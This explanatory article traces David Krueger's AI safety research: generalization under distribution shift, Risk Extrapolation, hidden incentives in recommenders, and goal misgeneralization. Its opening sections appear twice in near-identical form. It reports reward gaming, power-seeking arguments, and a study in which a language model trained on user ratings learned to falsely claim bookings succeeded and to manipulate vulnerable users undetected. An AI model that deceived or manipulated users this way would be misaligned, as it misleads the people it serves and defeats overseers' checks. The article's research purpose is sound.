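# David Krueger's AI safety research and advocacy, from Mila to Cambridge and back

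## How did David Krueger come to AI safety through Mila?

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montréal, and an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. Krueger works on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI leads to human extinction. Krueger previously worked at the University of Cambridge and the UK AI Security Institute, according to *David Krueger*, a profile from CIFAR, the Canadian body behind Krueger's research chair. Most of Krueger's technical papers concern how trained models behave in conditions their training did not cover. Developers often test models on data much like the training data, and a model can do well on those tests but go wrong elsewhere. In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger also announced a nonprofit, Evitable, as a bet that society will reject AI. In September 2026, Krueger warned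 that merely slowing AI development would not be enough, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026).

Krueger was worried about AI before becoming a researcher. Krueger earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Reed College in Oregon, and in 2012 came across Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the lectures made superintelligent AI seem possible within a few decades. Krueger went to Montréal to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, partly to learn why the experts were not alarmed. By Krueger's account, they had no good reasons, because almost nobody was thinking about the question, and for years researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

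Krueger offered this recollection to lawmakers while making a case. A statement from the Cambridge years, on the Future of Life Institute's page *David Krueger*, gives the same motive for entering the field. The fuller history in the doctoral thesis makes "nobody" seem a little strong, because the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig already discussed the risk in 2009. But the thesis also describes a backlash among machine learning researchers after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), when newspapers illustrated the subject with pictures from the Terminator films.

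The climate at Mila had begun to change by July 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical safety research. Two thirds of it was for Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest was for two professors at McGill. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that the funder wanted Bengio's students to be free to explore their own safety ideas.

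Bengio and Roland Memisevic supervised Krueger's master's degree, which he completed in 2015. For his doctorate, the title page of Krueger (2021), *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, names Aaron Courville as research director, the Université de Montréal's term for the supervisor, and Bengio as a member of the jury. People often describe Krueger as Bengio's doctoral student, an understandable mistake because some sources don't separate the two degrees. Mila's profile, *David Scott Krueger*, describes him as "working with" all three professors during his graduate studies, and a commenter in the forum thread *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research* called him "one of Bengio's grad students".

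In 2018, midway through the doctorate, Krueger interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on safety under Jan Leike. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote a research agenda on reward modelling, in which one system learns from human feedback what people want and a second is then trained using what the first has learned. Krueger himself emphasized trust, and argues that even with a perfect way of conveying what people want, it would be irresponsible to deploy a powerful system without justified confidence that the method had worked.

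### A classifier that looks at the grass

Suppose a team wants a program that decides whether the animal in a photograph is a cow. The team collects 2,000 photographs from dairy farms, half of cows and half of other animals. Grass happens to fill the background in 95% of the cow pictures and only 5% of the others.

The farm photographs form one domain: a source of data with its own distribution, its own mix of animals, backgrounds and light. A loss function scores each answer, here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier f on a domain is its average loss there:

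risk of f on domain e = average of loss(f(x), y) over the examples (x, y) in e

where x is a photograph and y the correct label. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization in the technical literature, means adjusting the classifier until this average is as low as possible on the training data.

The classifier might learn one of two rules. The rule "grass means cow" is wrong on 5% of the farm photographs, so its risk is 0.05. The other rule identifies cows by their shape. It might be wrong 10% of the time, a risk of 0.10, because fences and other animals hide part of the view. Average-loss training would then pick the grass rule. A real network would use both cues, but it would rely more on grass, and nothing in the training penalizes that.

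Testing on more pictures from the same farms doesn't reveal the problem, because the grass rule is wrong on about 5% of those too. But suppose the program is used on a beach, where half the animals are cows and there is no grass. The grass rule classifies every animal as "not a cow", so its risk rises to 0.50, while the shape rule's risk stays at 0.10. The change from farm data to beach data is a distributional shift. Grass is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on the beach after training on the farms.

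The beach is not far-fetched, incidentally. Krueger cites work by Beery and colleagues in which image classifiers failed to recognise cows on a beach.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct labels with rewards. A herding robot, for example, might receive a point for each cow it brings to the barn. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward over time, usually with later points counting for less. Designers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, such as a fraction of a point for approaching a cow, because learning is slow when rewards are rare. These added rewards can backfire, as in Krueger's example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and passes up a checkmate to capture more of them.

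Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. In his thesis, Krueger calls this "intent alignment" and mostly uses "alignment" alone for a system that actually does what its user wants. Capability is how well a system can understand the world and achieve things in it, so a very capable robot could still pursue the wrong goal.

Krueger sees two possible explanations when the classifier fails to recognize a cow on the beach. The network may lack the concept of a cow, or it may represent cows well enough but connect the label "cow" to something narrower, roughly "cow in a usual place". He leaves open which is right, and nobody could tell from the wrong answers alone.

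### Good scores as weak evidence

In the thesis, Krueger mainly argues that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, are often good evidence of a system's capability but not of its alignment, because systems keep reaching high scores in ways their designers did not foresee. In a boat-racing game that awarded points at checkpoints, an agent learned to cross the same checkpoint repeatedly, crashing as it went, and never progressed round the course. In another experiment, an evolutionary algorithm searched for simulated creatures that could run fast, scoring each by how far its body got from the start, and found a very tall creature that scored well by falling over.

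Poor generalization is another form of the same problem. Image classifiers that beat humans on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, did not work reliably on even slightly wider sets of real photographs. Researchers had also found adversarial examples, images that look like one thing to a person and another to the network, often because of changes too small for a person to see. Some of the patterns the networks were responding to turned out to be predictive, so the networks were solving the task with features that people do not use.

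That is fine for someone who only wants capability, since any feature that predicts the answer will do. It is a problem for alignment because people have preferences about a system's behaviour that the score does not measure. Krueger considers concepts beyond human understanding more worrying than crude ones, since a system that has them could outsmart the people checking it.

Krueger concludes that behaviour in new settings is useful evidence about what a system has learned. Testing a system on the beach photograph can show which of the two rules it learned, which a thousand more farm photographs could not do. I think this is the strongest part of the thesis, though Krueger concedes that it has limits.

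## How did David Krueger come to AI safety through Mila?

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montréal, and an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. Krueger works on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI leads to human extinction. CIFAR, the Canadian body behind Krueger's research chair, lists earlier posts at the University of Cambridge and the UK AI Security Institute in its profile page, *David Krueger*. Much of the technical work concerns how trained models behave in conditions their training did not cover. This matters because developers often test models on data much like the training data, and a model can do well there and go wrong elsewhere. Krueger has also drawn political conclusions. In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger announced a nonprofit, Evitable, as a bet that society will reject AI.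 In September 2026, Krueger warned that merely slowing AI development would not be enough, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026).

Krueger was worried about AI before starting a career in it. Krueger studied mathematics as an undergraduate at Reed College in Oregon, and in 2012 came across Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the lectures made superintelligent AI seem possible within a few decades. Krueger went to Montréal to study under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hoping to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned. Instead, by Krueger's account, nobody was really thinking about the question, and for years researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

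This is a recollection from long afterwards. A statement from Krueger's Cambridge years, on the Future of Life Institute's page *David Krueger*, gives the same motive for entering the field. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), gives a fuller history. "Nobody" seems slightly overstated in light of it, since the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig already discussed the risk in 2009. But Krueger also describes a backlash among machine learning researchers after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), when popular articles illustrated the subject with pictures from the Terminator films.

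In July 2017, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Mila of $2.4 million over four years for technical AI safety research. Two thirds of it was for Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest was for two professors at McGill. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) that Bengio's students should be free to explore new ideas of their own.

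Bengio and Roland Memisevic supervised Krueger's master's degree, completed in 2015, and Aaron Courville supervised the doctorate. The title page of Krueger's doctoral thesis names Courville as "directeur de recherche" (supervisor) and Bengio as a member of the jury. People often describe Krueger as Bengio's doctoral student, which is an understandable mistake. Mila's profile, *David Scott Krueger*, describes Krueger's graduate studies as "working with" all three professors and does not separate the degrees, and a commenter in the forum thread *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research* called Krueger "one of Bengio's grad students".

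In 2018, midway through the doctorate, Krueger interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on safety under Jan Leike. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote a research agenda on reward modelling, in which one model learns from human feedback which behaviour people want and a second system learns to maximise that model's scores. Krueger's own emphasis was on trust, arguing that even with a perfect way of conveying what people want, it would be irresponsible to deploy a powerful system without justified confidence that the method had worked.

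### A classifier that looks at the grass

Suppose a team wants a program that decides whether the animal in a photograph is a cow. The team collects 2,000 photographs from dairy farms, half showing cows and half showing other animals. Grass fills the background of 95% of the cow pictures but only 5% of the others.

The farm photographs form one domain: a source of data with its own distribution, its own mix of animals, backgrounds and light. A loss function scores each answer, here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier f on a domain is its average loss there:

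risk of f on domain e = average of loss(f(x), y) over the examples (x, y) in e

where x is a photograph and y the correct label. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization in the technical literature, means adjusting the classifier until this average is as low as possible on the training data.

The classifier might learn either of two rules. The first, "grass means cow", is wrong on 5% of the farm photographs, so its risk is 0.05. The second uses the animal's shape. Fences and other animals hide part of the view, so suppose this rule is wrong 10% of the time, a risk of 0.10. Training that minimizes average loss would select the grass rule. A real network would combine the cues but rely more on grass, and nothing in the training penalizes that.

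The grass rule is also wrong on about 5% of new pictures from the same farms, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the program is then used on a beach, where half the animals are cows and there is no grass. The grass rule labels every animal "not a cow" and its risk rises to 0.50, while the shape rule's risk stays at 0.10. The change from farm data to beach data is a distributional shift. Grass is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalization here means performing well on the beach after training on the farms.

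The beach is not far-fetched, incidentally. Krueger cites work by Beery and colleagues in which image classifiers failed to recognise cows on one.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct labels with rewards. A herding robot, for example, might receive a point for each cow it brings to the barn. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase its total reward over time, usually with later points counting for less. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, such as a fraction of a point for approaching a cow. These can backfire, as in Krueger's example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and passes up a checkmate to capture more of them.

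Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. In his thesis, Krueger calls this "intent alignment" and mostly uses "alignment" alone to mean that a system actually does what its user wants. Capability is how well a system can understand the world and achieve things in it, and a very capable robot could still pursue the wrong goal.

When the classifier misses a cow on the beach, the network may have no concept of a cow. Or it may represent cows well enough but connect the label "cow" to something narrower, roughly "cow in a usual place". Krueger raises both possibilities but leaves the question open, and nobody could tell which is right from the wrong answers alone.

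### Good scores as weak evidence

Krueger's central claim in the thesis is that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, are often good evidence of a system's capability but not of its alignment, because systems keep reaching high scores in ways their designers did not foresee. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points at checkpoints, so it learned to cross the same checkpoint repeatedly, crashing as it went, without progressing round the course. Another experiment used an evolutionary algorithm to search for simulated creatures that could run fast. Because the algorithm scored each creature by how far its body reached from the start, it found a very tall one that fell over.

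Poor generalization is another form of the same problem. Image classifiers that beat humans on the ImageNet benchmark were unreliable on even slightly broader sets of real photographs. Researchers had also found adversarial examples, which are images that look like one thing to a person and another to the network, often because of changes too small for a person to see. Some of the patterns behind these errors did help predict the correct label, so the networks were solving the task with features that people do not use.

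If capability is the only goal, a system can use any feature that predicts the answer. This is a problem for alignment, because people have preferences about the system's behaviour that the score does not measure. Krueger worries more about concepts beyond human understanding than about crude ones, because a system that has them could outsmart people.

Krueger concludes that behaviour in new settings is useful evidence about what a system has learned. The beach photograph does far more to show whether a classifier relies on grass or shape than a thousand more farm photographs would. This is the most convincing part of the thesis, although its terms are imprecise. Krueger knows of no rigorous way to separate alignment from capability, and admits that "generalizes like a human would" is hard to define or measure. A classifier that passes the beach test might also still fail on photographs taken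 in snow.

### The early case for existential risk

To explain how AI failures could go from misreading a photograph to causing extinction, Krueger starts with instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. A chess program that could turn the solar system into a computer for considering moves would probably win more often. An agent that plans far ahead therefore has an incentive to gain power whatever its final goal is, and this brings it into conflict with people, who also want control over the future. Krueger adds, however, that a system that pursues only immediate reward might have no instrumental goals.

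Such an agent would be less alarming if developers could tell it exactly what they wanted. Krueger appeals to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rewards are hard to write even for simple robots, and a powerful agent would need to learn far more complicated preferences. Krueger did think that training a model on a large body of human text, then adjusting it with a small amount of feedback, could work in at least some circumstances. Developers built the chat assistants of the following years in roughly this way. In 2021 Krueger called the method's success "somewhat tenuous and suspect", because the feedback carries so little information compared with the text. He also grants that the argument is not conclusive, and that a badly specified goal may just produce a system that performs poorly.

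Krueger expects competition to lead people to build agents with long-term goals, even though they could choose not to. Safety testing delays a product, human approval slows it down, and a shorter planning horizon makes it less useful. A developer who skips these precautions keeps the benefit but shares the danger with everyone else, so each developer will accept more risk than is good for society.

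The argument depends heavily on this step, which Krueger supports with a list of plausible trade-offs but no measurements of how large they are. An obvious objection is that misalignment makes a product worse, so its maker has every reason to fix it. Krueger partly agrees, since misalignment interferes with any task that is hard to specify. But the incentive may disappear too early. Krueger describes a stage between useless and truly useful systems called "apparent alignment", where a system performs well enough to seem useful and its serious failures are too rare, slow or subtle for anyone to have noticed.

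The thesis discusses two kinds of remedy, technical research and global coordination. Krueger was already willing to consider drastic coordination, including a ban on all AI research and development until suitable safety procedures exist. A thought experiment from his earlier work with Andrew Critch illustrates why better alignment methods did not seem enough to him. In it, everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter, as if each person had a perfectly aligned AI. Institutions that now restrain destructive competition might well collapse, because people would quickly find ways around them. In the statement for the Future of Life Institute, Krueger wrote that technical research may be important but "is unlikely to play a decisive" role.

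### The four papers

Most of the thesis consists of four articles. Krueger acknowledges that safety was not his main reason for choosing them, and he made the case for their relevance to it largely in retrospect.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* grew out of a workshop paper that Krueger conceived. It compares networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. Deep networks can memorize random data, but they tend to learn simple patterns first and memorize later. Stopping training early can therefore limit memorization, which improves performance when some of the training labels are wrong. However, the simple patterns a network learns first are not always the right ones.

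Krueger was sole first author of the article on Risk Extrapolation, a training method that aims for similar risk across domains. ServiceNow AI Research's page *David Krueger* lists the other two papers, *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, from a 2017 NeurIPS workshop, and *Neural Autoregressive Flows*, from ICML 2018. Ordinary training produces a single setting of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over many settings, and when likely settings give different answers, the system is uncertain. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* offered a way to represent that distribution, but in practice the method worked poorly when the distribution had several separate peaks. *Neural Autoregressive Flows* supplied a more flexible tool, and combining the two methods can in principle approximate the true distribution to any desired accuracy.

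Given the beach photograph, a classifier of this kind might detect that it can't classify the image reliably and pass it to a person, or request a label and learn from it. Krueger suggests that spotting such cases is easier than getting them right, because "I don't know" takes one bit of information, while the correct decision may take many. Krueger doubts that this approach is enough for the worst risks, where a single missed error could be fatal.

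Existential risk directly motivated a paper on hidden incentives, which is not one of the four articles and is only briefly summarized in the introduction.

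## What did the doctoral research show about models facing changed data?

During the doctorate, Krueger worked on two ways a model can come to face changed data, and released a paper on each in 2020. Risk Extrapolation is meant for cases where the world differs from the training set, as when the cow classifier is given photos taken at the beach. The paper on hidden incentives deals with cases where the model itself causes the change, as when a news recommender alters what its readers want to read.

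### Equal losses on two farms

Suppose the team photographs animals on two farms. The background matches the animal (grass behind cows, no grass behind anything else) in 80% of the pictures from the first farm and 70% from the second. Model A identifies cows by the grass, so its risk, the share of pictures it gets wrong, is 0.20 on the first farm and 0.30 on the second. Model B identifies them by shape. Its risk is higher because the photographs are bad, but it is 0.32 on both farms.

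Ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, picks model A because its average is 0.25 against 0.32. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains for the worst domain, also picks model A because its worst loss is 0.30 against 0.32. Group DRO does correct ordinary training's choice when a model's errors are more uneven across domains. In an example from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one model makes no errors on half the domains and 50% errors on the rest. Ordinary training prefers it to a model with 30% errors everywhere, while group DRO prefers the second model. But group DRO only protects against the domains the team already has and mixtures of them.

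Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, wanted protection against bigger changes of the same kind. If the grass goes from 80% reliable to 70% between two farms, it might be 60% reliable on a third. Their minimax form gives each model this score, where lower is better:

minimax score = (1 − m × w) × largest risk + w × sum of the risks

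Here m is the number of training domains and w is the minimum weight, a setting that controls how far to extrapolate. The score is the largest weighted sum of the risks over all weights that add up to 1, with none below w. Setting w to 0 gives worst-case training. A negative w puts a weight above 1 on the hardest domain and negative weights on the others.

With two farms and w = −1, the weights are 2 and −1. Model A scores 3 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.40 and model B scores 3 × 0.32 − 0.64 = 0.32, so the method chooses B for its lower score. Model A's 0.40 is the risk it would have on that third farm, where the grass is 60% reliable. In this example, the method chooses B with any minimum weight below −0.2.

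The variance form, usually called V-REx, is simpler:

variance score = β × variance of the risks + sum of the risks

The penalty weight β sets how much uneven risks count against a model, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. Model A's risks sum to 0.50 and lie 0.05 either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.0025. Model B's risks sum to 0.64 and have zero variance. B's sum is 0.14 higher, so the method chooses B once β exceeds 0.14 / 0.0025 = 56. Krueger's group preferred this variance penalty because it trained more stably and worked better.

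A spurious feature is more reliable in some domains than in others, so a model that relies on it has uneven losses. Both forms penalize that unevenness, which discourages the model from using the feature. The method will even raise the loss on the easiest domain to make the losses more equal, which looks perverse if one considers only the training scores. It also needs training domains that differ in how reliable the feature is. If grass were 80% reliable on both farms, model A's losses would be equal and the penalty would have no effect, however badly the model later did at the beach.

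### When equal losses point to causes

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues also proved that exactly equal losses can lead a model to the causes of the thing it predicts. The theorems have three main conditions:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the target.
- The domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the process that produces the target from its causes stays the same.
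- The target is equally predictable everywhere, given its causes.

One theorem covers linear systems and needs three domains for each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value. If a model puts the wrong weight on a variable, its losses can match only at values that solve a quadratic equation. There are at most two such values, so the third domain reveals the mistake. The other theorem doesn't assume linearity, but it requires equal losses under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many. The group rightly offers it as insight into the principle, because no dataset covers them all. Even the linear theorem's requirement is hard to meet when the inputs are the pixels of a photograph.

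The predictability condition causes the most trouble in practice. If the second farm is foggy, even the best shape rule will make more mistakes there, and Risk Extrapolation treats those unavoidable errors the same as errors from poor learning. It may equalize the losses by making the model worse on the clear farm.

Risk Extrapolation failed worse in the group's own simulations when the amount of noise in the target differed between domains. The penalty then favoured a model that relied on the target's effects instead of its causes. The main rival method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), did much better. IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, without requiring the losses to be equal. In one of the noisy tests, the mean squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was about 19 for Risk Extrapolation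 and 0.1 for IRM.

Risk Extrapolation outperforms IRM when the mix of inputs also changes, for example when one domain has far more of certain digits than another. Krueger's group built three image tests with such changes, and the variance form of Risk Extrapolation beat IRM on all three. It also did better than IRM and ordinary training on two simulated robot-control tasks with misleading extra inputs.

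Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same noise problem in safety training, in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They wanted a language model to refuse a harmful request however it is worded. A program can reliably check the model's answers to multiple-choice versions of the request, but answers to open-ended versions need a judge, which the model can fool. They show that the variance penalty can close the gap between the two versions by making the model worse at the multiple-choice one. Their replacement uses the multiple-choice result as a fixed reference and pulls only the open-ended behaviour towards it.

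### Colored digits and ordinary pictures

The best-known result for Risk Extrapolation comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The model must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Green digits are high 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

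A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 17.1% on the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Worst-case training scored 22.3%. The variance form of Risk Extrapolation scored 68.7%, IRM scored 66.9%, and a model given only grey digits scored 73.0%.

These numbers are impressive, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose the settings behind them by tuning on the test set. This matters because the method is sensitive to when the penalty rises. If it rises too early, the network settles on giving the same answer to everything. If it rises too late, the network has already memorized the training digits, and there are hardly any losses left to compare. A team that didn't know what the test domain looked like would have to guess the right moment, though the researchers suggest watching for the first signs of memorization.

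DomainBed, a test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, removes this help. Krueger's group tested the variance form on it, choosing settings only with held-out data from the training domains. On PACS, where a model trains on three of four image types (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and is tested on the fourth, the variance form scored 85.8% and ordinary training 85.7%. The variance form was half a point ahead on another dataset, VLCS, and 0.8 points behind on OfficeHome. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, it lost its advantage over ordinary training, scoring 52.1% against 52.0%. The 52.1% isn't comparable with the 68.7%, because DomainBed averages over different choices of test domain.

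Other DomainBed figures are similar. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints a PACS result of 85.5% for ordinary training and 84.9% for the variance form. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports averages over five datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.9% for the variance form. Nearly all of that gap comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, where they score 40.9% and 33.6%. On the other four, the two methods are effectively tied, averaging 68.9% and 69.0%.

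Ordinary training has also improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beats all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed. But some of the apparent progress may not be real. Large pretrained models often seem to handle new domains because similar pictures were already in their training data, according to work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues described in *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026).

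*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that the method does well on coloured digits and not on paintings because the misleading signal in Colored MNIST is simple and changes a lot between domains, while the changes in DomainBed are subtle and involve many features at once. Recent results for IRM fit this explanation. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, varied their strength between two training domains, and reversed them in the test. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

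That is good evidence for penalizing unstable features when researchers have arranged the domains to expose them. It is only indirect evidence for Risk Extrapolation, which the study did not test. Risk Extrapolation did work best of three such penalties in *RMBRec* (2026), a recommender that learns from several kinds of user behaviour.

None of these methods can guarantee accuracy on changed data, however well it is tuned. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that no rule using only the training domains can always pick the most accurate version of a model for an unrestricted new domain. If two versions disagree about even one photograph, each will be more accurate than the other in some possible domain. A developer therefore has to assume something about how the new data will differ, and Risk Extrapolation relies on one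 such assumption.

### Incentives that a learner doesn't notice

Unlike the farm classifier, which has no effect on the cows, a news recommender affects its readers. If its score is how well it predicts their clicks, the score can improve because the recommender gets better at predicting or because its readers become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's data that its own predictions or actions cause. Such a shift can be good. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its data.

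The paper distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner does it. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. For example, a recommender that considers only the current click may never learn that driving away unpredictable readers would improve its later performance.

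Developers often rely on incentives staying hidden, usually without thinking about it. Krueger and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal one, even if the measure of success stays the same. Their examples mostly involve meta-learning, in which an outer learning process selects or adjusts the learners trained in an inner process.

### A game against one's past self

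To show this happening they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by half a point on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but lowers its reward on the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

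The experiment used learners that should care only about the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. It fails if it cooperates, because it is then giving up reward now to improve its future situation. This is harmless in the game, but a recommender with the same habit could show people articles that make them more predictable next month.

Learners with ordinary training almost always passed. The group then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

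Early in training, when learners' choices are still partly random, one learner might cooperate 90% of the time and another 10%. A learner that cooperates with probability c on each step earns (c − 1)/2 on average, so these two earn −0.05 and −0.45. The inner training pushes both towards defecting because it optimizes only the current step's reward. But the outer process compares scores that include the effects of earlier moves, so it tends to replace the defector with a copy of the cooperator. With enough learners and frequent copying, cooperation spreads and persists, even though the reward is unchanged and the inner training is still short-sighted.

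A longer time horizon cannot fully explain the cooperation, because population-based training produced some even when it copied learners after every step. The group's other explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so cooperating is correlated with being in a good position.

They tested this without meta-learning, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But learners mostly repeat their previous move, which can make the two estimates about equal. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating roughly 80 to 90% of the time.

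Those five runs belong to a larger set of 30, of which 10 failed. In all 30, the experimenters started the learner in the cooperative state and gave it one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. So Q-learning can reveal the incentive, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often it would do so by accident.

### News readers and context swapping

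The simulated news recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks. The simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials that used population-based training with 20 that didn't.

With population-based training, the recommenders' accuracy rose faster, but the readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of reader typically dominated after a few hundred steps. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than those without it at the same accuracy, though they caused less below 60%. Better prediction alone therefore doesn't explain the greater change.

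The experiment shows that the choice of training method can strengthen a recommender's influence on readers. It can't show that real recommenders change people, because the researchers built that influence into the simulation. The pattern also held only when the readership shifted faster than individual interests, and the researchers call the model "an extremely crude representation of reality".

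Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so cooperating no longer helps it get copied. This brought cooperation down nearly to the ordinary level in the small tests, although with ten learners and copying at every step it still reached 20% in some cases. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

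In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mostly hindered learning. The likely reason is that each copy of the environment develops its own kind of readers, so a recommender that moves between copies keeps facing an audience it hasn't learned. Real platforms would have this problem too, and their users also talk to one another, which violates the method's assumption that the copies don't interact.

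### Chatbots and user feedback

Newer experiments show more directly that systems can learn to influence the people who score them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well. It learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In conversations about harmful choices, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, because simulated users who went ahead with those choices gave better ratings afterwards.

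Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else, so standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Adding safety data to the training barely helped. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

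The incentive in these experiments was not very hidden, since the ratings rewarded manipulation within a turn or two. The experiments support Krueger's broader worry about learners that improve their scores by changing people more than they support the specific claim about meta-learning. None of the users were real, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

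In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an automated judge found manipulative cues in 8.8% of responses about public policy when the model had not been told to manipulate, and in 30.3% when it had. The study did not test whether training on user feedback caused these cues.

There is less evidence for the slow influence in Krueger's news simulation, where a system changes its audience now and benefits later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attributed to unstable training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) repeats the worry that personalized chatbots could gradually shift their users' preferences, but argues for it without measurements.

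## What did the Cambridge work show about wrong goals and unsafe language models?

Krueger ran a research group at the University of Cambridge from June 2021 to September 2024. CIFAR lists papers from those years on reward gaming, harms from increasingly agentic algorithms, and how language models may learn to trust more reliable sources. Two other projects follow more directly from the thesis: a set of experiments on agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, and a long agenda of open problems in the safety of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

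### Competent but wrong

Suppose the herding robot trains only on farms where the barn is at the north end. On a new farm with the barn in the south, it might get stuck against fences and herd nothing, which is a loss of capability. Or it might round up the cows expertly and drive them north. It would then still be capable, but it would be pursuing a proxy goal, "take the cows north", which matched the intended goal in training but doesn't on this farm. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization. They think it might be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one only causes accidents.

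A correct reward doesn't prevent this. The boat-racing agent in Krueger's thesis scored well because its points rewarded the wrong behaviour. The herding robot gets points for the right behaviour, but it scores badly on the new farm because the barn was always in the north during training.

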